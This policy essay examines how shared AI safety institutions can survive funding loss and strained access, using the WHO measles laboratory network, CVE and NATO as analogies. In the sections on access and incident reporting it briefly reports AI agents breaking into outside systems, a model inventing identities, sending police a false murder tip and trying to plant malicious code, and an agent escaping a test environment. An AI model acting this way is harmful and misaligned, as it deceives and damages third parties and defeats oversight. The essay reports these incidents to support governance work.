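The Global Measles and Rubella Laboratory Network lost its main funder. Doctors can easily confuse measles with other illnesses that cause fever and a rash, so a country often needs blood tests to know whether it has an outbreak. The network's laboratories confirm cases and identify the strain of the virus, which helps officials trace its spread and decide where to vaccinate. The network has 760 laboratories and handles about 500,000 samples a year, according to Swissinfo's *WHO's global lab network faces collapse without new funding*.

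The United States paid for the WHO's measles laboratory network for its first 25 years, most recently giving about $8 million a year. The Trump administration ended this support after the president ordered the country's withdrawal from the WHO in January 2025. The United States had also been giving the WHO $5 million a year for measles specialists in Geneva, regional offices and affected countries. In Michigan Public's *The Global Measles Laboratory is 'under severe threat of collapse'* (2025), the CDC cited the president's order as the reason for the decision and said it would continue to fund measles laboratories in the United States.

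The explanation for cutting the network had nothing to do with the danger from measles, which was not falling. Global cases had more than tripled since 2020. Europe had just recorded its highest number of cases in 25 years, and Texas and New Mexico were dealing with an outbreak of roughly 300 confirmed cases.

Figures published since the cut are mixed. Africanews' *Measles deaths hit historic low, WHO warns of vaccine gaps* (2026) reports a WHO estimate of 72,000 measles deaths in 2025, the lowest on record, but also large or disruptive outbreaks in 59 countries, 11 of which had been declared free of the disease. The United States lost its elimination status in November 2026, after more than 5,400 cases that year, according to The Straits Times' *WHO sounds alarm as measles fight falters*. When the cut was made, the WHO's head of immunisation predicted many more deaths, and the global estimate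 for 2025 does not support that prediction. But deaths depend heavily on vaccination, and the network did not close, so the estimate does not show that the world can do without the network.

### Eight million dollars or twenty-two

The WHO Foundation, a charity that raises money for the WHO's work, puts the network's "global budget" at $22 million rather than $8 million on its page *Global Measles & Rubella Laboratory Network*. The page also describes the CDC as "historically a major funder", whereas Swissinfo wrote that the network relied entirely on American money.

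The WHO Foundation does not break down its $22 million figure, which probably measures something different from the $8 million budget. A WHO spokesperson said that the budget was low because some laboratories in rich countries provide their own staff and buildings. The larger figure may include some of those costs, or the salaries of the WHO's measles specialists. The United States was paying 36 per cent of the $22 million if that total includes neither the specialists nor any other American money, and 59 per cent if it includes the specialists.

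For a director facing a cut, the money the central office can move matters more than the larger total spent on the network. Money that a rich country spends on its own laboratory can't pay to transport samples in a poorer country. A payer with a modest share of the total may still provide nearly all the money that the central office can send where it is needed.

The United States gave the network technical help as well as money. *Measles and rubella* explains that in 2014 the CDC started a programme to check the quality of the network's molecular tests. Of the laboratories that submitted measles results in 2023, 97 per cent passed. Such checks let countries trust each other's findings. If the payer that runs them leaves, another member with both the money and suitable specialists has to take them over.

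According to its *Health Emergencies Appeal*, the WHO Foundation began an emergency appeal for $3.6 million to support 22 high-risk African countries and 20 priority laboratories. By the end of 2025 it had raised $2 million, a quarter of what the United States had paid the laboratory network each year. The ELMA Vaccines and Immunization Foundation promised half of that sum, and the Skoll Foundation, Delta Philanthropies and individual donors matched it. The WHO Foundation credits the money with keeping tests, sample transport and emergency coordination going.

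The network still had 762 laboratories in a July 2026 report, *Progress Toward Rubella and Congenital Rubella Syndrome Elimination*. This is somewhat reassuring, but a laboratory can remain a member while testing fewer samples or waiting longer for supplies. The number of samples tested and how quickly results came back would better measure how much of the network survived.

### How large a share is too large

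A director can estimate the damage from losing the largest payer before it happens. Suppose an evaluation suite costs $10 million a year, and $6 million of that is fixed. The fixed part pays for what the testing depends on, such as specialists, secure computers and records. The other $4 million pays for additional tests, which the director can postpone.

If a payer that supplies 80 per cent of the budget leaves, $2 million remains. The suite then needs $4 million in savings to cover one year's fixed costs. If five payers contribute equally and one leaves, $8 million remains. The director has to postpone half of the additional tests but can keep the staff and records.

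| Largest payer's share | Income after it leaves | Savings needed for one year's fixed costs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0 | $6m |
| 80% | $2m | $4m |
| 50% | $5m | $1m |
| 40% | $6m | None |
| 20% (five equal payers) | $8m | None |

An institution can lose a payer and still cover its fixed costs if that payer's share of the budget is no larger than the share that isn't fixed, which here is 40 per cent. Directors can make an institution safer by lowering fixed costs as well as by finding more payers. If the suite rented some of its computing only when needed, and so cut its fixed costs to $5 million, it could survive the loss of a payer that provides half the budget.

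A year's savings may not be enough, because new payers take time to find. If the suite replaced a quarter of the lost money in the first year, as the measles network did, it would recover $2 million of the $8 million and need $2 million in savings to cover that year's fixed costs. But counting on this would be risky, because the measles network protects children from a familiar disease and well-known health foundations supported it. Donors might find it harder to understand what they would be saving by funding an AI test suite.

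An agreement could instead require a departing payer to give a year's notice and pay its share for that year. The suite's account should already hold that money when the notice period begins, because a payer can give notice and still not pay. The United States gave the WHO a year's notice but left its dues unpaid.

When a shared institution loses its largest payer, its records and the knowledge of how to run it have to survive, as well as its funding. CVE's records would have remained public after the contract expired, so another organisation could have used them to continue the catalogue. An AI institute can prepare by keeping a second copy of its test software and incident records with another member, under rules that keep the test questions secret. If Britain left the International Network, which its institute coordinates, the other nine members would need somebody who already knew how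 to organise the joint work.

### When several payers leave together

Five equal payers are much safer than one large one only if they make their decisions for different reasons. Suppose each payer has a 10 per cent chance of leaving in any year. If one payer supplies 80 per cent of the money, the suite has a 10 per cent chance each year of falling below its fixed costs. With five equal payers, three would have to leave in the same year, and the chance of that is less than 1 per cent if their decisions are independent.

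Now suppose that in one year in ten, ministers everywhere read that the danger was exaggerated, and each payer has a 50 per cent chance of leaving. In the other years the chance is about 5.6 per cent, so the average is still 10 per cent. The chance that at least three payers leave in the same year rises to about 5 per cent. The suite then looks far better protected than it would be with the single large payer, but it is only twice as safe.

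Several payers can cut funding at the same time without coordinating. American and European health aid both fell in 2025, and African laboratories depended on both. *The need to strengthen laboratory leadership, systems, and networks*, a report on an August 2025 workshop, cites an unpublished survey of 30 African countries. More than half relied on donors for core laboratory work, and half could not have kept services going for more than three months without outside money. Several countries reported delays in buying test chemicals, repairing equipment and transporting samples.

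AI institutes face a similar problem because concern fell in several governments at once in 2025. Ten governments that joined during the same alarm may be more likely to stop paying at the same time than one government, one levy on developers and one endowment. Staggered renewal dates also help, since a single bad year then affects only some of the agreements. An institution should ask what would make each payer leave. In this example, if members that supply more than 40 per cent of the money would leave for the same reason, it should save as if they were one payer.

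### Slower decisions and duplicate standards

More payers also mean more departures. If each of five payers has an independent 10 per cent risk of leaving in a given year, the chance that at least one leaves that year is 41 per cent. Each loss is small, but the director would have to look for a replacement about once every two and a half years.

Decisions can also become slower, depending on how the payers vote. If each of the five independently has a 90 per cent chance of accepting a proposal, all five will accept it only 59 per cent of the time, while at least three will accept it about 99 per cent of the time. Requiring unanimity therefore gives up much of the benefit of having more payers. Majority voting avoids the delay, but a government that loses an important vote may leave.

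In August 2026, Cerkovnik discussed a proposed law that would have created a 15-member board to set CVE's policies. CISA, NIST and the senior bodies that assign identifiers would have had permanent seats, and others, including foreign governments, would have had rotating ones. She welcomed formal recognition but worried about rules that would make CVE less flexible. She mentioned a new trial in which selected AI companies can assign identifiers to flaws found with their own models. The trial may require people with AI expertise in the programme's leadership, and a law that fixed the seats could make it harder to add them. Cerkovnik was not neutral, because her agency would have had to share control under the proposal, but her concern is relevant to shared AI safety institutions because AI tests change at least as quickly as CVE's rules.

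Duplicate standards could do more lasting damage. If two catalogues assigned different numbers to the same 96,000 flaws each year, someone would have to match the entries before users could combine them. Scores on a common AI test would be just as hard to combine if two institutes changed the test in different ways.

CVE has mostly avoided such a split so far. GCVE remains compatible with CVE's identifiers, and the European database uses them. ENISA has also taken on more responsibility within CVE. It gained the right to assign identifiers in 2024. In November 2025 it began overseeing other organisations that assign them, and it now wants the same rank as CISA and MITRE. The remaining risk is political, as CSO Online reports early discussions about amending the EU's Cyber Resilience Act to refer to an identifier managed by ENISA instead of CVE.

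ENISA's approach suggests a way to keep AI tests running if the main institute fails. A second institute would learn to run the common suite with the same software and scoring rules, and would periodically check that it gets the same results. This would cost some money every year even if the backup is never needed, but far less than maintaining two separate suites.

### When AI companies pay

AI developers are obvious candidates to replace a government that stops paying, because they have money and their products create the need for testing, but an evaluation institute they fund would have to judge its own funders' models. The Alignment Project, run by Britain's AI Security Institute, is an example of a public body combining company money with other sources. It funds research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend.

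In February 2026 the British government announced that the project had more than £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). Its other backers include Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, and philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries.

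OpenAI's share is about 21 per cent, so the project would still have more than £21 million without it. The announcement does not list the other contributions, so outsiders cannot work out how much the AI companies provide in total. These companies could all reduce their contributions at once if investors lost confidence in AI.

The arrangement is partly protected from company influence. The money pays for grants to researchers, while the institute's core budget comes from the government. The advisory board includes academics from several universities, the head of an independent research group, and a scientist at Google DeepMind, which develops AI. OpenAI's vice-president of research, Mia Glaese, said the hardest problems need independent teams that test different assumptions.

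The project might still favour research that helps companies sell more reliable products over research that could justify delaying a release. The institute's testers might also hesitate to publish a damaging result about a company that supports their colleagues' work. Nothing in the announcement suggests that either has happened, but either could happen without anyone explicitly demanding it, so outsiders would find it hard to detect.

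The test for the largest payer also gives a rough limit on this influence. A company can threaten the evaluation suite's survival, even without saying so, if its departure would leave the suite unable to cover its fixed costs. With fixed costs of $6 million out of $10 million, a company would need to contribute more than 40 per cent to have that power. Four developers that paid 15 per cent each would have the same power if they acted together, so the suite should keep developers' combined voluntary contributions below 40 per cent, and preferably well below it.

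A limit on contributions doesn't remove every conflict of interest, so the suite could also take developers' money in advance, pool it, and give them no say in which models it tests or when it publishes. It should publish its funding agreements, since users have as much reason to know the funders' terms as CVE's board has to see the contract with CISA.

Philanthropies usually have less at stake in the results, but their trustees can change priorities without asking voters or a legislature, and an emergency gift does not commit them to give again. The measles network still needs steady funding to replace what the United States provided.

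A foundation should agree on the terms of its departure when it first gives money. If it contributes $2 million a year to the evaluation suite, it could promise to pay $1.5 million, $1 million and $0.5 million over its last three years. Those payments would cost the foundation $3 million in total, and the director would have to find only another $500,000 each year.

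## Keeping members sharing data and access

A well-funded institution can still fail if its members stop sharing data and access. In September 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute had its budget settled for years ahead but could not get access to Anthropic's latest model. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) calls the institute the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates the most advanced models. More money could not have solved the problem, because American companies own those models and the American government can ask them not to share.

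### The total, the weakest and the best

How much damage a member does by losing interest depends on how the members' efforts combine. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two alternatives to economists' usual assumption that the supply of a public good was the sum of everyone's contributions. Under a weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines how much everyone gets, and under a best-shot rule, the largest does.

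*Why Cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) similarly sorts global public goods into those that depend on aggregate effort, the weakest link or the single best effort. Anomaly's 2009 review of the book, also titled *Why Cooperate?*, gives examples. Most countries had to stop using certain chemicals to protect the ozone layer, and every country has to take part to eradicate polio, but one country could build a missile system to divert an asteroid.

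The value of an incident database depends mainly on the total number of reports, so a company that stops reporting takes away only its own. The value of a monitoring network depends more on where its coverage is weakest, because a danger that starts where nobody is watching can spread before the other members know about it. Blomquist and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI and suggest giving priority to basic monitoring wherever companies develop or deploy it.

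Writing a test for an evaluation suite is closer to a single best effort, because once one institute has a good test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon, the others can use it. But Blomquist and colleagues treat common standards for assessing safety as an aggregate effort, because developers could move to places that don't apply them. So an evaluation suite needs one very good author for each test and many members willing to use the results.

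Suppose five members put different amounts of effort into a shared institution, which they score as 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2.

| | Total (incident database) | Smallest (monitoring network) | Largest (test writing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five contribute | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| The member giving 10 stops | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| The member giving 2 stops | 28 | 0 | 10 |

The database loses a third of its reports if the largest contributor stops, but only 7 per cent if the smallest does. The network has a gap whichever one stops. The gap remains even if that member formally leaves, because a danger can still start in its country. The remaining members would still detect any danger that reached them, but later.

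Losing the smallest contributor barely affects the test suite. The suite survives the loss of its largest contributor only because another member has kept working at level 8. If the other members had relied on the largest contributor and stopped writing tests, its departure would cut the score from 10 to zero.

### How neglect spreads between members

Hirshleifer concluded that free-riding should do less harm under a weakest-link rule than under the usual sum, and more harm under a best-shot rule. Suppose an extra unit of monitoring costs a member £1 million, and an extra unit of protection is worth £3 million to it. If everyone else is at level 6 and this member is at 5, it gains £2 million by moving up to 6. It cannot leave the job to the others, because their monitoring doesn't cover its territory. Under a best-shot rule, a member can rely on someone else's test, because a second test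 that is no better than the first adds nothing.

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested these predictions with players who took turns and found strong support for them. Governments in a monitoring network have a harder task than the players did if they cannot see how carefully the others are watching.

Under the weakest-link rule, neglect can also spread. If one member's effort falls from 6 to 2, every member gets only level 2 protection. Each of the others can then cut its effort to 2 and save £4 million without losing any more protection. A director who waits for the next annual review may find that several members have already made the same cut.

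Helping the weak member would be cheaper. Returning it to level 6 costs £4 million and is worth £12 million to each of the others, so any one of them would gain even by paying the full cost. *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens*, a review that covers shared disease surveillance, lists such side payments among the ways to improve cooperation, along with repeated dealings, concern for reputation and funding tied to performance. It adds that these methods work only if members can monitor one another and think the arrangement fair.

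The record of disease surveillance is worse than the experiments might suggest. Michaud's article on emerging infections describes surveillance in most countries as weak, which can delay the recognition of a pandemic. Yet *Infectious Disease* (2006), by the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, reports that Barrett expected surveillance to be one of the two kinds of global health work with the highest returns. The simple model assumes that every member can match the rest. But a poor country may want the protection and still lack the laboratories, and a government with a new AI institute may not yet have enough people who can test a model.

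### Washington's request

The British institute receives new models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers. On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute until the American government had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and an American official called it the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

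The institute kept some access. Its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month that it had no access to Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic said was available only to a set of American organisations. But he said it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. British officials played down the effect of the request.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had already reversed the request, so developers could again give the institute early access. Reuters described that report in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), published by the Straits Times, but had not yet received a reply from the White House or either company.

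Also in October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon. The announcement did not name all the models, according to the Indian Express. Gemini is made by Google, not one of the two companies in the reported request, so the statement does not show that the institute had received Mythos 5.1. Narayan said he was confident about future access, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology should be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

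A director could easily miss this kind of loss in the usual performance figures. If an institute tests nine of the year's ten leading models, its coverage is 90 per cent, but the missing model may be the most capable. The institute should record which models it did not get access to, and how many days it had to test each of the others before release.

### Why alarm did not secure access

Cooperation became strained while concern about AI was high. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reports that Australian officials had disclosed an OpenAI agent's break-in at a health website just one day before Politico reported the request. OpenAI and Anthropic had also just warned the United Nations Security Council about the risks of powerful AI and urged governments to work together.

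Hirshleifer thought that disasters bring out unselfish behaviour because a community's survival may then depend on each person doing their duty, much as in a weakest-link situation. The AI alarm of 2026 had a different effect because it could lead governments to want either more people testing a dangerous model or fewer people having it. The White House favoured the second, saying it wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models.

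That reason is partly right. If each of ten institutes had a 1 per cent chance of letting an unreleased model leak, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one leak would be nearly 10 per cent. The model's security depends on its least careful holder, but one thorough test may be enough for everybody, so it would make sense for a few institutes with strong security to test each model and send the findings to the rest. Testers can also work through the developer's own computers, without receiving a copy that somebody could steal.

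Such an arrangement works only if the institutes with access share what they learn, and the American administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June. CAISI might still have shared findings privately. But a partner that can neither test a model nor read the results has to rely on the developer's account.

A second tester is useful because it may notice something the first missed. TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu* reports that in a test by a British government institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented false identities, contacted real people and tried to put malicious code into a widely used open-source project. The institute called it the most serious case of AI deception on record. Anthropic and the American government both had reason to want that information.

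A time limit on the American review could have met both governments' concerns. Suppose a developer finishes a model eight weeks before release. If the review takes six weeks, British testers have two weeks left, and if it has no deadline, they may have none. If the governments agreed that partners receive access after three weeks, unless the reviewing government gives a specific security reason for delay, British testers would have five weeks. The governments would need to agree on this limit before the next dispute over a model.

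### Agreements between institutes

Britain has been signing agreements with other countries' AI bodies. *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes a memorandum that ministers signed in Canberra on 25 May 2026. The two countries' AI institutes promised to share research findings, good testing practice and information about what advanced models can do. They may also exchange staff.

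In October Britain and Canada renewed their 2024 partnership. The text printed in The St Kitts Nevis Observer commits them to work on compatible security standards and regularly exchange information about new capabilities and testing methods. They will share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. They promise only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, which followed a meeting on 12 November, is looser still. In it, ministers agree to "explore collaboration" on several subjects, including sharing testing practice.

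These agreements cover the methods, staff and findings that the institutes themselves control. None of them promises access to a model. The model that Britain lacked access to in September belonged to an American company, and neither Australia nor Canada could have supplied it.

Under bilateral agreements, an institute that knows how a partner runs its tests can take over some of the partner's work in an emergency. If an AI agent breaks into a government's website, that government can warn others before the attack becomes public. Because each agreement depends on only two governments, it can continue when other members of the network quarrel.

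But bilateral agreements are a slow way to connect everyone. The International Network's ten members would need 45 agreements to link every pair, and officials would have to keep each one active. Intelligence channels also exclude some members, since six of the ten do not belong to the Five Eyes.

The network as a whole agrees most easily on methods, perhaps because members give up little by sharing them. But members have their own aims even when they work on methods. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that CAISI takes part to advance practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will continue to advocate for American interests. A member with such aims may keep attending meetings on methods while withholding models.

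Loosely worded agreements are also easy to neglect in a quiet year, because members can stop cooperating without breaking a promise. Two institutes could instead agree to test at least two models together each year and to tell each other about any serious incident within three days. If a year passed without a joint test, the ministers responsible for the two institutes would have to explain why.

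### Duties to report

A legal duty is harder for a company to ignore than a voluntary commitment, but a duty that rests on a president's order may end when that president leaves office. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department began requiring some developers to give it information about powerful models before release, including the results of safety tests. Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024) describes this as the first formal programme of its kind. The department used a 1950 law, the Defense Production Act, to carry out an executive order by President Biden. Industry groups objected that government review would slow innovation. The department would not name the companies covered, so outsiders could not tell whether any had failed to comply. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

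On 9 October 2026 the Trump administration's Super Intelligence Force also said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, the group called this a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, but did not explain how anyone would check compliance or what penalties would follow.

It isn't clear that this was a legal requirement. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, the group was still considering mandatory reporting when its head, Jay Clayton, gave an interview on 17 October. Its recommendations are due at the start of February 2027. A company that wanted to stay on good terms with the White House had a strong reason to report in the meantime, but that reason would weaken if officials lost interest.

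| Arrangement | What it can provide | Who can end it | Main weakness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access agreement | Models before release | The developer, perhaps at its government's request | The White House asked two developers to withhold models |
| Agreement between two institutes | Methods, staff and findings | Either government | No promise of access to models |
| Duty to report | Incident reports and sometimes test results | The legislature, or a president if it rests on an order | No stated checks or penalties |

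An institute needs some incident reporting and some early access to models. It can learn from incident reports what went wrong after a company started using or testing a model, but they can't replace a test before release. If a company discovers a failure later and keeps it to itself, the institute won't learn of it through early access.

### What makes a company report

The developer may be the only one who knows an incident has happened. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that when OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into outside systems during testing, some of the affected organisations never noticed. The White House accord that followed does not require companies to publish their audit results.

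Companies can also be slow to report. One of Anthropic's models sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, and TRT Haber reports that the company took more than two months to tell the police. According to UA.News, Anthropic also told the State Department that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and the rest in August. The department processed none of them.

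Whether a company gains by reporting an incident depends on what reporting costs it and how likely others are to find out anyway. Suppose an incident will cost the company $2 million in lost business and bad publicity once it becomes known. If the company says nothing, there is a 20 per cent chance that someone discovers the incident, in which case the company loses the $2 million and also pays a fine. On average, silence is cheaper unless the fine is at least $8 million.

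A director can reduce the fine needed in two ways. If outside audits raise the chance of discovery to 50 per cent, a fine of just over $2 million is enough. If the company can report in confidence, at a cost of only $500,000, a fine of just over $500,000 is enough even if the chance of discovery stays at 20 per cent. Confidentiality is particularly useful for near misses, since outsiders have little chance of discovering them and legislatures are unlikely to set huge fines for events that hurt nobody.

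An AI incident-reporting scheme could follow the model of confidential reporting schemes for pilots. Staff would remove the company's name and other identifying details before sharing the lesson with other developers. A company that reported promptly would also receive some protection from penalties for the incident. This protection should not cover deliberate or reckless conduct, or false reports.

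Current AI arrangements do not combine these features. The AI Incident Database is public, and it cannot promise companies protection from penalties, which only a government can do. The Super Intelligence Force could arrange such protection, but Clayton has said that Americans want to know the government is "the cop on the beat". TRT Haber reports that the group threatened consequences for late reports. That threat may prompt companies to report serious incidents that would probably come out anyway, but a company has little reason to tell an enforcer about a mistake that nobody else noticed.

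Two reporting channels would be better. Companies would have to report serious incidents under their own names to an authority with the power to investigate. They would report near misses in confidence to a separate office that could not punish them, and that office would supply the shared database. Confidentiality can protect companies from justified criticism, but rules can limit this by requiring companies to notify any person or organisation their models have harmed or hacked, whichever channel they use.

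People who send reports also need to see that their reports are useful. If a developer reports that its agent escaped from a test environment and hears nothing for a year, its engineers may not report the next escape. The office could send every contributor a short account of similar cases and what stopped them. This takes staff time, but a director under pressure to save money should not treat it as optional.

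### Terms that governments have reason to keep

No authority can compel governments to cooperate the way a government can compel companies to report. Barrett therefore argues, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), that agreements between states have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member does better by keeping the agreement than by breaking it. A threat to punish members helps only if they believe it. Euro countries had rules to restrain one another's budgets, but when some members challenged the rules in late 2003, the others did not impose the threatened penalties.

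Disease reporting had the same difficulty. *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Laxminarayan and Malani, 2006) described the international legal requirements to report outbreaks as weak. Every country benefits from a warning, but the country that gives it may lose trade and tourists, so it bears most of the cost.

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer had stronger incentives because, once enough countries had signed, those that refused to comply faced trade sanctions. Each additional member made the sanctions more expensive for those outside, and members could be confident that others would not undercut them. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change applied to only 38 wealthy countries, so more than 150 others could benefit without doing anything. Anomaly warns against giving treaty design all the credit, because substitutes for ozone-damaging chemicals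 were fairly cheap, while cleaner energy was expensive.

Each member of the International Network could require an independent test before a powerful AI model went on sale in its market, and accept a test by any other member's institute. A developer would then need only one test to sell in all ten markets. If Britain alone imposed the rule, a company might release its models there later, but delay would cost the company much more if most members had the same rule.

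The United States is unlikely to join such a scheme at present. When Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for one set of global AI principles and standards in September 2026, Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". Burnham still hopes to agree an AI pact at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which summarises a December 2026 Politico article, says he would need American and Chinese approval, and that few people know what form the pact would take.

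Members that cannot threaten one another can still offer something in return for data and access. The WHO's influenza network, to which vaccine makers contribute, also depends on countries sending it virus samples. A country that sent samples but could not afford the vaccine would have good reason to stop sending them. Those who run an AI network should likewise consider what each contributor gets back. A developer that provides a model early could receive the full test results in time to fix any faults before release. A government that reports incidents promptly could have first use of new tests or a larger say in which tests the network writes next.

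Some benefits are too important to use as rewards for contributing. If a network finds a flaw that could let an AI agent take over hospital computers, it should warn every country, including those that have contributed nothing. Withholding the warning would punish people who had no part in their government's decision, and the attack might spread from their hospitals to those in other countries. Votes on the network's programme and early use of its tests are safer rewards, because withholding them from a government for a year would hurt nobody.

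## Staying useful in quiet years without losing the purpose

Members have more reason to keep paying and sharing data in calm years if the institution helps them with problems besides the danger that led them to found it. The best-known example is NATO, which its members founded in 1949 mainly to deter a Soviet attack and kept after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

### Why NATO outlived the Soviet threat

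NATO outlasted the Cold War, although many realists, who explain international politics mainly by the power and interests of states, expected it to fall apart. They thought an alliance pools strength against an enemy, so its members have no reason to stay together once the enemy has gone. In *Institutional Assets and Adaptability*, Wallander (2000) tried to explain why NATO survived.

Wallander begins with the common argument that maintaining an existing institution is usually easier than creating a new one. That can't fully explain why some institutions last, because the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, also existed but did not last. She therefore looks at an institution's assets, meaning its rules, norms and procedures. Some suit only one problem, while others are useful for many but less effective for any single one. She compares the first kind to American naval bases in the Pacific,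 which cannot move if the danger appears elsewhere, and the second to aircraft carriers, which can.

On this account, an institution outlives the threat it was created to meet if its members have other problems, its assets help with them, and adapting it is easier than building a new one. Wallander sorts NATO's assets into three groups.

| Asset | Examples | After 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| General | A council for joint decisions, a shared military staff, compatible equipment | Members used them for peacekeeping |
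| Specific to the Soviet threat | Nuclear strategy, large forces stationed in West Germany | Members cut them heavily |
| Specific to mistrust between members | Multinational command, civilian control of armed forces | Members extended them to former enemies |

She also said it would count against her theory if NATO had survived by turning its anti-Soviet forces to new problems, if it had been unable to use its general assets, or if its new work had not grown out of its old ways of managing mistrust.

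Most of the evidence fits. The United States reduced its troops in Europe from 325,000 to 100,000, and the European members cut their forces by more than 500,000. In 1990, NATO kept 70 to 90 per cent of its units ready to act within two days. By 1999, it kept only 35 to 60 per cent ready within thirty days. Meanwhile, a new programme, the Partnership for Peace, taught non-members NATO's methods of planning and exercising, so some of them could work with its peacekeepers in Bosnia. One American official said that without common standards, equipment such as nozzles would not fit.

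But the change took years. When the war in Bosnia escalated in 1992, NATO had planned and trained only to defend its own members, and its commanders and politicians were reluctant to do anything else. Its main peacekeeping mission there began after the peace agreement of November 1995, five years after NATO declared that the Soviet Union was no longer an adversary. An AI institute that waits for a quiet period before looking for other work may run out of money before it learns to do that work.

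### American power and officials' jobs

Waltz, a leading realist who had predicted NATO's decline, offered a simpler explanation in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000). He argued that the United States kept NATO alive because the alliance gave it influence over European foreign and military policy. In 1991, for example, an American official warned European governments against forming independent positions on defence. Expanding NATO was also useful in American politics because it appealed to voters of East European descent and to arms manufacturers seeking new customers.

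Wallander replies that American power cannot explain the general pattern, because the European Union also adapted successfully in the 1990s while the United States was at best indifferent to it. The EU's case shows that an institution can adapt without American support, but not that NATO would have. One of her interviewees conceded that the American air force had provided 85 per cent of the Kosovo mission. The two explanations are compatible. Washington wanted influence in Europe, and NATO's staff and procedures gave it a better way to get that influence than a new organisation could have.

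Officials' self-interest is a weaker explanation. Waltz cites a count of 2,640 officials at NATO headquarters in 1993, most of whom presumably wanted to keep their jobs, but he thinks governments decided the outcome. McCalla argued similarly in *NATO's persistence after the cold war* (1996) that organisations strongly tend to preserve themselves, but that NATO lasts only while its members want it to. NATO also cut its command headquarters from 65 to 20, which officials would be unlikely to choose if they were in control and mainly wanted to protect their posts.

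Officials can still influence what an institution does next. Waltz mentions the March of Dimes, an American charity that looked for a new cause after the victory over polio and settled on birth defects, which Waltz thought was consistent with its original purpose. Funders will reasonably be suspicious when people whose jobs are at risk announce a new use for their institution. A signed order from someone who wants the work is better evidence that the work is useful than the director's opinion.

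Wallander's evidence is fairly narrow. She drew on NATO documents and interviews with 15 American officials and one analyst, all of whom had worked on NATO policy, and she acknowledges that one surviving alliance cannot explain why others fail. Hindsight also makes it easy to call an asset general once people have reused it. The director of an AI institute could avoid that mistake by listing now which staff, software and agreements would be useful to someone with no interest in catastrophic risk.

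NATO's example only partly fits AI. Its members gave up forces designed for a Soviet attack because the Soviet Union no longer existed, whereas an AI institute may come under pressure to give up its tests for severe harms while models are still failing them. NATO retained its members' promise to defend one another, which became valuable again after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2014 and 2022, but the members had to rebuild much of the readiness they had given up.

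### Institutions that survive without doing much

International institutions close more often than NATO's long life might suggest. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) found that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 had died. Later research based on the same data puts the share at about 39 per cent of 561 organisations. The 2018 paper also found that organisations with large and varied memberships tended to last longer, and that governments often prefer creating a new organisation to reforming an old one. The US government did much the same in October 2026, when it set up the Super Intelligence Force although it already had CAISI.

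Good management can't prevent every closure. *What Kills International Organizations?*, which uses data from 1815 to 2016, identifies outside shocks as a leading cause of death. Size seems to offer some protection. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) found that major organisations die at considerably lower rates than minor ones. It is unclear how much size itself helps, because governments probably give the most money and staff to the organisations they already value. Even so, 21 major organisations have died since 1815. In some of those cases, members decided that a replacement was worth its high cost, or wrote off what they had already invested, which is a reason not to rely too much on Wallander's argument.

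Counting closures misses institutions that still exist but achieve little. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, measured the vitality of international economic organisations from 1950 onwards. About 52 per cent were alive and functioning, 38 per cent were what she called zombies, which still existed but were not truly active, and 10 per cent were essentially dead. About 42 per cent of the survivors were therefore zombies, so a funder could not have assumed that an organisation was doing its job just because it still existed.

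Gray found that vitality was associated with a secretariat's ability to attract talented staff and act independently. Causation could run either way, since able people may avoid an organisation that already does little. An AI institute can still monitor both. If it fills its posts only with people who could not find work elsewhere, or needs a ministry's permission for every test, it may be becoming a zombie even while its budget is secure.

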